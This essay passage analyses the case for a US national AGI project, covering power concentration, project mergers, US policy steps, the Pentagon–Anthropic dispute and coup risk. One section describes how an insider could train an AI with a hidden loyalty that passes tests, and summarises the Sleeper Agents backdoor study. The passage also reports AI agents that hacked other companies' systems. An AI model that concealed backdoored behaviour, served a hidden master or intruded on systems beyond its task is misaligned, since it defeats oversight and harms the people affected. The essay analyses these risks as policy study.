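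He argues that the institutions restraining the American government have lasted for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days. He also rejects the idea that several private projects would keep one another in check, noting that nobody restrains the government's nuclear power by giving companies their own arsenals. Harris and Harris similarly want procedures like those for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked.

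This argument is about who may use the weapon, not who must lead its development, which is the subject of premise 3. These roles are usually separate, as when Boeing builds bombers and military officers decide where they fly. A law could put military uses of AI under the president and Congress and leave development to companies.

The separation works less well in an intelligence explosion. A lab that uses its AI systems to improve AI would extend its lead before delivering anything to a customer. Rules about military use would come too late, so officials would need authority inside the lab. For anyone who expects an intelligence explosion, this is a better reason for a government-led project than the need for money or chips. But it supports government control even if a private lab could win the race alone, and it assumes that the government would use the power lawfully.

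Aschenbrenner thinks a government would also make better emergency decisions than a group of competing companies. For example, safety tests of a new system might give ambiguous results, and a three-month delay would help, but intelligence agencies report that China has just stolen the current model. He doubts that regulators could keep up with choices like this. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would handle them competently either, and prefers it mainly because he has even less faith in startups.

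The events of 2026 justify some of his distrust. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. But OpenAI paused training that September, which shows that a company can also be more cautious than the president.

### One project or several

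Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single Western AGI project with several in their December 2024 research note for Forethought. Their question is narrower than premise 3, because a government could direct several projects at once. But supporters of a government-led project expect much of the benefit to come from merging the labs, so the comparison is a good test of what they hope to gain.

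A merger would reduce racing among Western developers, since the main competitors would be working together. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is easy to overestimate, because teams within a project can race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Some competition also improves safety. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. The head of a single merged project would not have had a competitor's promise to match, as Altman had Amodei's promise about outside evaluators in September 2026.

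Pooling computing power would probably speed up the American effort, at least at first. Suppose three American companies have equal amounts of computing power, each company's supply grows fourfold every year, and progress depends only on that supply. Merging them would give one project three times the computing power of each company. A single company would need about nine and a half months to reach that level, so the merger saves that much time. The gain comes only once, because the merged project then grows at the same rate as before.

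If moving people and equipment delays work by four months, the merger's net gain is five and a half months, and an American lead of six months grows to eleven and a half. But suppose China responds by merging three equal labs of its own. The American lead then returns to six months if China has the same delay, or falls to two months if it has none. Hadshar and Davidson mention that China might centralise faster and more efficiently, which could leave the United States with a smaller lead than it started with.

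Four months may be optimistic. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic, and perhaps less innovative because fewer groups would be trying different ideas. Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb supports them. After Einstein's letter of 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American uranium committee ignored its report for months. The full-scale effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" about AI as well, which is a problem for a plan based on the idea that a few months could be decisive.

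A merged project might also be harder to pause. A larger lead would give it more time to pause for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that if the US government had created the project to beat China, a pause would be harder to defend politically, even with a comfortable lead.

Merging should make theft harder because it leaves fewer systems to defend. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and Chinese spies have an independent 30 percent chance of stealing each one. The spies need to succeed only once, so their overall chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A single project with the same defences would lower that to 30 percent. Without a merger, the government could lower it to about 32 percent by making all three companies meet a security standard that cut the risk at each to 12 percent.

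The risk could also rise above 30 percent after a merger. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, before its defences were ready. The project might grow to have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. They think merging would help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and resources to respond to better defences by trying harder.

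China might also try to slow the American project down. Hadshar and Davidson mention a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut off most of the supply of advanced chips. Nobody has good evidence about how strongly Beijing would react to a merger, and its reaction could determine whether merging helps or hurts.

They therefore consider the overall effect very unclear, but they tentatively think centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. The government could write rules to limit a single project's power and share access to its systems. But officials could later drop those rules, whereas separate companies have to keep competing to survive.

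Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that centralising would make the United States much more likely to reach AGI before China, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights. This objection matters even to someone who is less worried about power concentration. If they are right, a merger would do little to achieve the goal that premise 3 says it is necessary for. They describe their work as a rough note, and it does not estimate the size of any of the effects, so it casts doubt on premise 3 but does not refute it.

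### Trust, ownership and the wrong kind of technology

Lawfare, a website about law and national security, has objected that a national AGI project would reduce public trust in the government. The Manhattan Project could stay secret because the country was at war. In peacetime, the government would be asking people to accept secrecy about a technology that may affect their jobs and electricity bills. Many of them do not want AI development to speed up. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow it.

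Supporters can reply that people don't trust the companies either. In the same poll, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. A government project could at least answer to Congress. How much that would reassure people depends on what Congress could reveal, and most members of Congress knew nothing about the Manhattan Project when they voted to fund it.

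The R Street Institute rejected government ownership and control of AI in June 2026. It belongs to a free-market tradition that distrusts officials' ability to choose technologies. Competing companies try different methods and go out of business if they choose badly. A government with a single project may keep paying for a method that doesn't work, especially if nobody outside it can see the results.

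The Manhattan Project is a partial answer to this objection, because it shows that a well-funded state project can try several methods at once. It pursued several ways of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium. But its scientists had a clear goal and knew when they had reached it. People disagree about what the last step to superhuman AI would be, so competition among methods is probably more valuable now than it was then.

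Other writers reject the comparison with the bomb because they think AI is more like a general industrial input. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that in past industrial revolutions, a country gained more from spreading a general technology through its whole economy than from inventing it first. If AI is like this, a closed national project is a poor way to compete, because it might produce an excellent system that hardly any factories, hospitals or schools could use.

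Aschenbrenner thinks AGI will be "more like nukes than the internet". He accepts that superintelligence will have civilian uses, but thinks they can wait until the most dangerous period has passed. He notes that nuclear technology also had both civilian and military uses, and that Boeing drew on its work on military bombers to build the 707 airliner.

AI could be an industrial input and still have capabilities that can be used as weapons. The two companies that found the weaknesses in internet cryptography also sell general-purpose AI systems to the public, and they told the US government first, although it did not direct their work. This suggests that a government can get early access to a dangerous capability without leading the work. But that access depended on the companies' willingness to cooperate, since both came forward by choice. A law requiring companies to report such discoveries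 would remove this dependence and cost much less than a national project.

### What Washington has done so far

Since November 2025, the Trump administration has taken or considered several steps that might look like the start of a national AGI project. Whether they amount to one depends on whether officials decide what AI companies build and who may use it.

The Genesis Mission sounds most like a government-led project. In the executive order that launched it on 24 November 2025, President Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order requires the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, train AI models on them and use those models to speed up research. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 technology companies, including Nvidia,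 Google and OpenAI, met officials that December to coordinate.

The government directs the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in science, but the programme gives it no control over what OpenAI or Google train for their other customers. The programme could still become the basis of a national AGI project, because the Energy Department already has secure sites, large computers and thousands of scientists with clearances.

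The talk in June and July 2026 of government shares in AI companies is harder to judge, because much would depend on the terms. When the government took about ten percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it accepted no seat on the board. A five percent stake in OpenAI on similar terms would bring in money but give officials almost no say in its research. The government holds only a single "golden share" in U.S. Steel, but that share lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants. A golden share in an AI lab could let the president block the release of a model. That would be a real step towards control, though a veto is weaker than the power to order a lab to build something.

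The executive order of 29 September 2026 mostly changes a name. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), federal agencies must now say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one. The president's science adviser was given until 28 November to draft a new definition for Congress. Until Congress adopts one, an email spam filter can count as "super intelligence" in federal language. A government plan to lead the world in "super intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with building AI far more capable than humans.

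Trump and the companies signed their one-page accord on the same day, and he called it "morally binding". Basu reports that it sets out four layers of checks, among them review by outside evaluators and independent oversight at board level, and that it mentions possible future laws only vaguely. The companies also promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times. Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Under the accord, the companies remain in charge of what they build but are expected to supervise themselves more carefully. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take over because he did not trust the labs to supervise themselves.

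On 4 October the president announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its task, in his words, is "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's research chief, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office (Gulf News, *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). They report to the president and his chief of staff.

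The Force resembles the top of a chain of command, with intelligence and defence officials reporting straight to the president, but it has no authority over anyone outside the government. Its job is to coordinate federal agencies and to deal on the agencies' behalf with AI companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and others. It would matter much more if Congress gave it a large budget or the power to license training runs.

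In November, the administration was preparing to name more than two dozen American companies as AI "national champions", including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan to help them sell packages of chips, models and other products abroad against Chinese competitors, although the term "national champions" suggests that they would work for the state. The Commerce Department already runs a similar export programme, under which companies may get diplomatic support, federal financing and quicker export licences. The plan makes more sense as part of a competition for customers and influence than as part of a race for a decisive strategic advantage, in which a government would want to keep its best models at home.

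None of these steps is a national AGI project. Officials direct the Genesis Mission but aren't trying to build AGI with it, and the companies that are trying to build AGI still choose what to train. The United States remains near the loosest end of the range, with private companies doing the work and the government acting as customer, promoter and occasional partner.

Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, to make officials ask around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. AI agents did break into other companies' systems in 2026, but the president responded with a voluntary accord. This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, though the forecast runs until 2028. Stolen model weights might produce a stronger reaction, particularly if China stole them.

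## Would power be safe in the winner's hands?

Suppose a shock of this kind led Washington to start a national AGI project that won the race. A few American officials would then hold the power that racing is meant to keep from China. Premise 4 is that this would be much less dangerous than China holding it.

### Why supporters trust a democratic winner

Supporters compare how the United States and China restrain their leaders. An American president has to win elections and obey the courts, and can't dismiss judges or close newspapers. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts and the press, and the army belongs to the Party instead of the state. When China's legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, 2,958 members voted in favor and two voted against. The Special Competitive Studies Project, in a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, credits the American founders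 with creating branches of government that "share and constrain each other's authority".

No Chinese court could force Xi Jinping to reverse a decision, but American restraints on presidents have sometimes held even in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that he had no authority to do so, and he gave the mills back.

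Supporters can also point to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs and did not use them to make the Soviet Union submit. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks, because the American arsenal was very small at first and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response.

Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States remains a liberal democracy. But they object that winning the race could end American democracy.

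### From foreign armies to citizens at home

Katzke and Futerman reply that if superhuman AI could overpower a great power's army, it could also overpower the society that built it. The people in control might be one company, the project's leader or part of the national security establishment. They would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Democracy would depend on their goodwill and competence. If nothing could restrain them, the best outcome might be what Katzke and Futerman call "enlightened despotism".

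This argument also assumes that very few people control the AI. An AI that lets a country defeat China doesn't necessarily let one person seize power within that country. If a thousand officials each ran part of the system and could refuse to cooperate, a president would still have to persuade them. Some weapons, such as a missile shield, would also be of little use for seizing power at home.

The argument is also stronger in another way than Katzke and Futerman make it. Fearon's case against world domination relies on nuclear retaliation, but American citizens have no nuclear weapons to deter their own president. A president who wanted to be a dictator would also start with lawful command of the army and much of the police. AI too weak to disarm China might therefore be strong enough to end American democracy, so someone who rejects premise 1 still has reason to worry about a power grab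 at home.

Katzke and Futerman think that an AI compatible with democracy would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. Working out which principles, and how to make a system follow them, would take political philosophy and ethics as well as engineering. They doubt that a race would leave enough time or openness for this.

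### How a national project could lead to a coup

In the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the most detailed account of the danger. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

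The perfectly obedient robots that Aschenbrenner describes would make such cooperation unnecessary, and AI systems could also replace the officials who audit spending, prosecute crimes and run elections. Replacing the soldiers would probably take years in a military as large as the American one, which has about 1.3 million people on active duty, but a few loyal units in the capital might be enough for a coup.

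A national project could also leave everyone outside it without comparable AI. In the earlier example, a six-month lead became a five-year lead in capability. Members of Congress, state governors and journalists who could use only the AI sold to the public might fall behind the project in the same way. The project's leaders would have far better help with strategy, persuasion and hacking. Long before anyone called it a coup, they could use that help to win one political fight after another, perhaps legally.

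Secrecy would reduce the number of people able to object. Researchers at the kind of closed site Aschenbrenner wants would probably know only what their own work required. An employee who noticed something wrong might have no one with a security clearance to report it to. As AI took over the research, even fewer people would know what the latest system could do.

Somebody inside the project could also train the AI to have a hidden loyalty, so that it behaved normally in tests but served one person when it mattered. Researchers at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) that a simpler version is possible. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one method made the models better at hiding it. Loyalty to a person would be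 harder to train in than a reaction to a date. But once AI systems do most AI research, one with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to its successors.

An emergency would make all of this harder to prevent. If intelligence agencies reported that China was three months from superintelligence, few members of Congress would vote to delay military AI for a long audit. The president could deploy it before anyone had decided whose orders it should follow when the president and the courts disagreed.

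The paper argues about a technology that does not fully exist, and it can't establish how likely such a coup is. Its claims about exclusive access and secrecy are probably more urgent than its claim about robot armies, because exclusive access and secrecy could arise as soon as the project had a large lead.

### What the rival adds to the danger

Much of this danger would exist even without a race with China. Armies would want machines that follow orders, and governments would want cheap AI officials. If the United States were the only country able to build superhuman AI, Americans would still have to worry about who controlled it.

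Fear of a rival makes a national project more rushed and secretive. Without that fear, Congress could hold open hearings on how the AI should behave, the army could spend years testing whether robots refused illegal orders, and there would be less reason to merge the labs. Each of these precautions takes time, reveals information or divides resources, so a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to give them up. The fear also gives a leader an excuse, as when Yoon justified martial law partly as protection against North Korean communist forces.

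This matters because premise 4 compares two winners, while a government has to choose between racing and not racing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States has a 70 percent chance of getting there first without a national project and an 85 percent chance with one. Suppose also that a Chinese winner would be 60 percent likely to impose a lasting tyranny, and an American one 10 percent likely. Then the overall risk of tyranny is:

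- without the project, 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 60% = 25%
- with the project, 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 60% = 17.5%
- with the project, if haste and secrecy double the American risk, 0.85 × 20% + 0.15 × 60% = 26%

In the last case, an American winner is still three times safer than a Chinese one, so premise 4 is true, but the project has made tyranny slightly more likely. Someone who thinks the United States would almost certainly lose without a project would get a different answer. Supporters therefore need to show that an American winner would remain safe after a race, and they can't do that by pointing to the present constitution alone.

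### The Manhattan Project and the presidency

The Manhattan Project shows how few people may know about a national project. Most of its workers didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. By the summer of 1944, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had told only a handful of congressional leaders, who helped get the project funded without telling their colleagues what the money was for.

Harry Truman was not one of them. As a senator, he led a committee that investigated waste in war contracts, and in 1943 he asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Nobody briefed him when he became vice president in January 1945. Roosevelt died on 12 April, and that evening Stimson told Truman briefly about a new explosive of enormous power. Truman received a full briefing on 25 April. The United States bombed Hiroshima less than four months after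 he took office.

When Truman became president, the plans for using the atomic bomb were so far advanced that General Groves later described Truman's decision as one of noninterference. A new president or Congress could likewise inherit a national AGI project, with little time to understand it before it produced something decisive.

Even so, nobody used the Manhattan Project to seize power, and it remained under an elected president. But an atomic bomb is a poor tool for a coup because it can't arrest opponents or run a ministry. The project is therefore good evidence of how secrecy affects oversight, but not of what would happen if a weapon could also replace soldiers and officials.

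In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argues that the Manhattan Project permanently expanded the president's power. It produced a weapon that one person could decide to use without asking Congress. Wills also argues that the project became the model for a permanent system of secret budgets, security clearances and covert operations, which presidents used to escape oversight long after the war.

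Other historical accounts give the bomb a smaller role. Arthur Schlesinger Jr.'s *The Imperial Presidency* (1973) describes presidents gaining power through a long series of wars and foreign crises. Before nuclear weapons existed, Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court, and Franklin Roosevelt forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps. Congress also took back some control over nuclear policy. In 1946 it transferred the bomb programme from the army to a civilian commission, overseen by a new joint congressional committee that became very powerful.

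The historian Alex Wellerstein traces the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons partly to a wish to restrain the military. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told the army not to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. But concentrating authority in one elected person later left nobody with the power to overrule that person.

Wills seems to overstate how much the bomb expanded presidential power, since presidents were already gaining power in other ways. But he is right about how long the arrangements lasted. The fear of Germany that led to the Manhattan Project ended in 1945, and eighty years later the president could still order a nuclear attack alone.

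### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how an American government can use national security to pressure an AI company. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, when it told the company that autumn to accept "all lawful uses" of the model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

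A leader planning a power grab would want both abilities. Amodei gave more immediate reasons for refusing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that they might become necessary. He also noted that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The same statement strongly supports using AI to defeat autocratic adversaries, so the company that resisted largely agreed with premise 4.

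On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a company from defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the law ambiguous and thought that whether it allowed the government to compel Anthropic would depend on exactly what the government demanded.

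Anthropic refused. Within days President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

The government had a serious argument. In a post quoted by MeriTalk, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly objected to a supplier of vital military AI keeping control over lawful uses of it. Voters elect the president, not Amodei, so a company veto over military decisions is hard to reconcile with democracy. But Anthropic's restrictions were only contract terms, and the court found that the company could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the military used its models.

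On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but could not punish the company in this way. She noted that the department had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after the ban, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

But a month later, a different court, in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes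 the court's reluctance to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

Supporters of premise 4 can fairly cite this case. A company defied the president, criticised him in public, sued his government and won in one court, none of which a Chinese company could safely do. But the first full ruling took six months, which was the leader's whole advantage in the earlier example. Courts this slow might protect a company's contracts but fail to stop a power grab.

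A national project would also have fewer people able to refuse the government's demands. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so the military could get what it wanted even if one company refused. If officials ran the only project, no separate company would be left to refuse.

The case is weaker evidence about racing in particular, because the government justified its actions by citing the needs of military operations and its distrust of Anthropic, not the danger that China would reach superhuman AI first. A race would probably increase such pressure, but the dispute shows that a government can apply it without a race.

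### Whether private control would be safer

Supporters of a national project can reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that private labs are less accountable than a government and could also seize power. Some critics on the left agree. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, supports government control because he distrusts the companies' owners, not because he fears China. He argues that the public can't leave a technology this dangerous to "oligarchs".

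Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how a company could turn into a dictatorship. In a company, the chief executive or the board would normally decide whom the first AGI should obey. If the board decides, the chief executive might outwit it, win over the largest shareholders or start ignoring them. Even if the company's rules held, a small group of shareholders would have ultimate control. Democratic governments have more legitimacy and at least some experience of restraining political power.

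But Forethought also observes that a private company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company's own government has an army, can monitor the company and can take it over by force. A government-led project doesn't face that check at home, so the case for public control is strong only if somebody outside the project can still restrain it. The Super Intelligence Force would be a poor check, because its leaders answer to the president.

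Private labs could still try to seize power with the government's help. A lab might supply the military with AI that is secretly loyal to the lab's chief executive, and the military might not notice. Several suppliers would make this harder because they could test one another's systems, and no single company would control the whole force. This is partly why Hadshar and Davidson tentatively preferred several projects to one.

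Neither officials nor executives are trustworthy enough to hold this power alone. A government can restrain companies, and companies can restrain a government a little if they keep their own AI and are free to refuse its contracts. A national project that merged the two would weaken both restraints.

### What the winner does next

Even a benevolent winner would have to decide what to do about the countries behind it. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen challenges supporters of racing to state their exit plan. He imagines that the United States gets AGI a year before China and shows it off. China's leaders realise their mistake and start a crash programme, which is easier because they now know AGI is possible and can copy much of the work. Branwen asks what the United States would do during that year.

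He considers several answers. The government could hack Chinese projects continually, or seek a United Nations ban on rival AGIs and bomb the Chinese mainland to enforce it. It could share its AGI with China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until China caught up. He rejects letting the AGI find a solution, because it might only recommend one of the plans the government was already unwilling to carry out.

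The winner would have to keep suppressing rivals indefinitely. Stopping China once would not stop India, Russia or a later Chinese government, and stopping rivals would get harder as AI became cheaper to build. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been falling nearly threefold each year. If the first superhuman system needed 100,000 chips and the requirement fell threefold a year, a copycat would need about 400 chips after five years and about two after ten. The winner could start by monitoring a few giant data centres, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary offices in every country.

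A state with that much surveillance and a standing threat of force would be imposing its will on everyone else, even if it used its power only to prevent rival AI. Advocates of racing fear this same domination from China. Other countries would have to trust the winner never to use its power for anything else.

Letting rivals catch up avoids this, but then it is unclear what the race achieved. If China gets superhuman AI a year later and the world remains reasonably safe, coming second was not fatal for China and might not have been fatal for the United States.

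Supporters have a better answer than those on Branwen's list. The winner could use its lead to build defences. It could replace weak encryption, protect its nuclear forces and learn how to control advanced AI before a rival had any. Being first would then lead to a safer start to a world in which several states have superhuman AI, but not to permanent supremacy. This plan is reasonable and fits Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of the lead to work on safety. But the winner would have to accept that its advantage will end, after its government has told the public for years that losing the lead would be a catastrophe.

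Branwen also asks who "you" refers to when supporters say what "you" would do with the lead. The people who argue for a national project may not be the ones who run it. A project that began in 2026 might finish after the 2028 presidential election, and its advocates can't know who will win or whether the winner will share their plans. To accept premise 4, a supporter has to trust any president who might be in office when the project finishes.

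### Countries outside the race

American elections and courts do much less to protect foreigners. A citizen of Brazil or Indonesia can't vote for the US president, and the US Constitution gives people abroad little protection from American surveillance. In 2013, documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden led to reports that the United States had monitored the phone of Angela Merkel, the chancellor of Germany, one of its closest allies. Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance also covered only Americans, and its terms for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

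Many countries would prefer an American winner to a Chinese one. Taiwan and Japan have obvious reasons, and American allies have usually been able to refuse American requests without fearing invasion. But this preference doesn't mean they want either state to dominate. A country outside the race may be better off if no state wins decisively.

Forethought takes countries outside the project seriously partly because they could interfere with it. If they expected the first AGI project to become a world government, they might attack, steal the model weights or cut corners on safety in their own projects. Forethought therefore recommends giving these countries major benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. It also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by one government, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian.

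The note puts less weight on giving everyone a vote. It argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including all eight billion adds only about one or two more. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. Among countries likely to join a coalition, the figure was 31 percent. These figures are a reason to fear that a global vote could favour authoritarian rule. But the people left out would be most of humanity, and they have little reason to accept this calculation.

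Some countries could bargain for more than assurances. The Netherlands has the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Forethought notes that countries could threaten to withhold such supplies unless they get access to the model weights. They would have to do so early, because a winner with superhuman AI might learn to make everything it needed at home.

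## Does racing make a rival's bid for domination more likely?

Foreign governments can react to a national AGI project as soon as it starts. Premise 5 is that racing does not make the feared outcome more likely. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the United States could lose, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI that either side builds. Each would defeat the purpose of racing. Some of this danger exists whether or not the United States races, so premise 5 is false only if racing adds to it.

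### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A state that feels unsafe builds up its forces. Its neighbours can't be sure that it only wants protection, so they build up theirs, and the first state ends up no safer than before. This can happen even if nobody wants a war.

Britain and Germany were in this position before the First World War. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship far more powerful than any before it, and Germany began building its own. By 1909 the British government feared that German shipyards were secretly speeding up. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", it ordered eight battleships. Germany was in fact building fewer than Britain had feared. Britain won the race, and by 1912 Germany had largely stopped trying to catch up. But the two countries now distrusted each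 other much more, and Britain had moved closer to Germany's rivals, France and Russia. It is hard to say whether Britain would have been safer with fewer ships, since a stronger German navy could have cut off its food supply.

Robert Jervis explained in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell each other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Superhuman AI probably meets the second condition. The same system could design a missile shield or look for weaknesses in a rival's command network, and a foreign government watching the data centre by satellite could not tell which it was doing.

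The dispute over whether attacking would be easier than defending is much the same as the one over premise 1. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, the dilemma is fairly mild. But supporters of racing can't rely on this argument, because they believe the first state to finish could overpower all the others, and an arms race is most provocative under those conditions.

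Supporters of national AGI projects can best answer that the security dilemma applies only to states that mainly want to be safe. A state that wants to dominate will arm itself whatever its neighbours do, and their restraint makes its task easier, as Britain and France learned with Germany in the 1930s. The public evidence about China shows no crash programme and no clear plan for world domination, so it fits the security dilemma better than it fits the 1930s. But this evidence is about China today, and a race could change China's aims as well as speed up its AI development.

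### What might wake Beijing

In "Why a US AI 'Manhattan Project' could backfire", Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, reports what people told him during a two-week trip to China. He found plenty of technical skill but little money or political will behind a race to AGI. When he asked what would make the Chinese government take AGI seriously, most people said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile American state project would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance.

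Todd advised anyone who wants to keep the American lead to stay quiet and hope that things remain as they are. If the United States did start a project, he thought it would also need much stricter export restrictions.

A few private conversations are weak evidence about what the Chinese leadership would do, and events since then give only partial support. American officials have begun using much more provocative language. The White House announced a race for "global dominance", and the president compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. China has not visibly responded with a crash programme, so provocative language alone doesn't seem to be enough to trigger one. But Todd's contacts were talking about an actual project, which the US government has not started.

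China has reacted more strongly to measures that hurt it. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and in May 2024 China set up a state investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) to build up its chip industry. China had created two similar funds before the restrictions, so the restrictions can't be the only cause. Still, China's response is a reason to doubt that export restrictions would cancel out the alarm caused by a national project, since they might add to it.

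Aschenbrenner expects commercial progress to prompt a serious Chinese AGI effort anyway. In that case, an American national project would change only when that effort starts. But timing matters a lot in his argument, because he thinks a few months could be decisive. If the project brought the Chinese effort forward by a year and sped up the American one by six months, the United States would be worse off relative to China. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race could have the same effect, because China may feel compelled to start racing once it believes everyone else is, even if it is not racing now.

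### Could a project avoid provoking an attack?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state with reason to fear a rival's project might attack it. If superhuman AI would let its owner disarm a nuclear power, China would have to stop an American project before it finished, because afterwards it would be too late. They think a project could avoid a significant risk of war in only three ways:

- China does not realise what superhuman AI would mean.
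- The United States hides how much progress it has made.
- China thinks it is likely enough to win that it won't risk a war.

They reject the first possibility because a rival that doesn't understand superhuman AI isn't racing to build it, so the United States has no one to outrun. But the United States could use the time to build a lead before China understood what was at stake, which is roughly what Todd recommends. That strategy requires not alerting China, and asking Congress for a new Manhattan Project would alert it. It may also be too late, since the November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, discussed an intelligence explosion.

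Katzke and Futerman also think deception is unlikely to succeed. They argue that China could monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements, and that a project unable to protect its model weights from spies would struggle to hide its progress. They are probably right that a whole project would be hard to hide. The last step would be easier to hide, because a software intelligence explosion could happen inside existing data centres, where satellites would detect nothing new.

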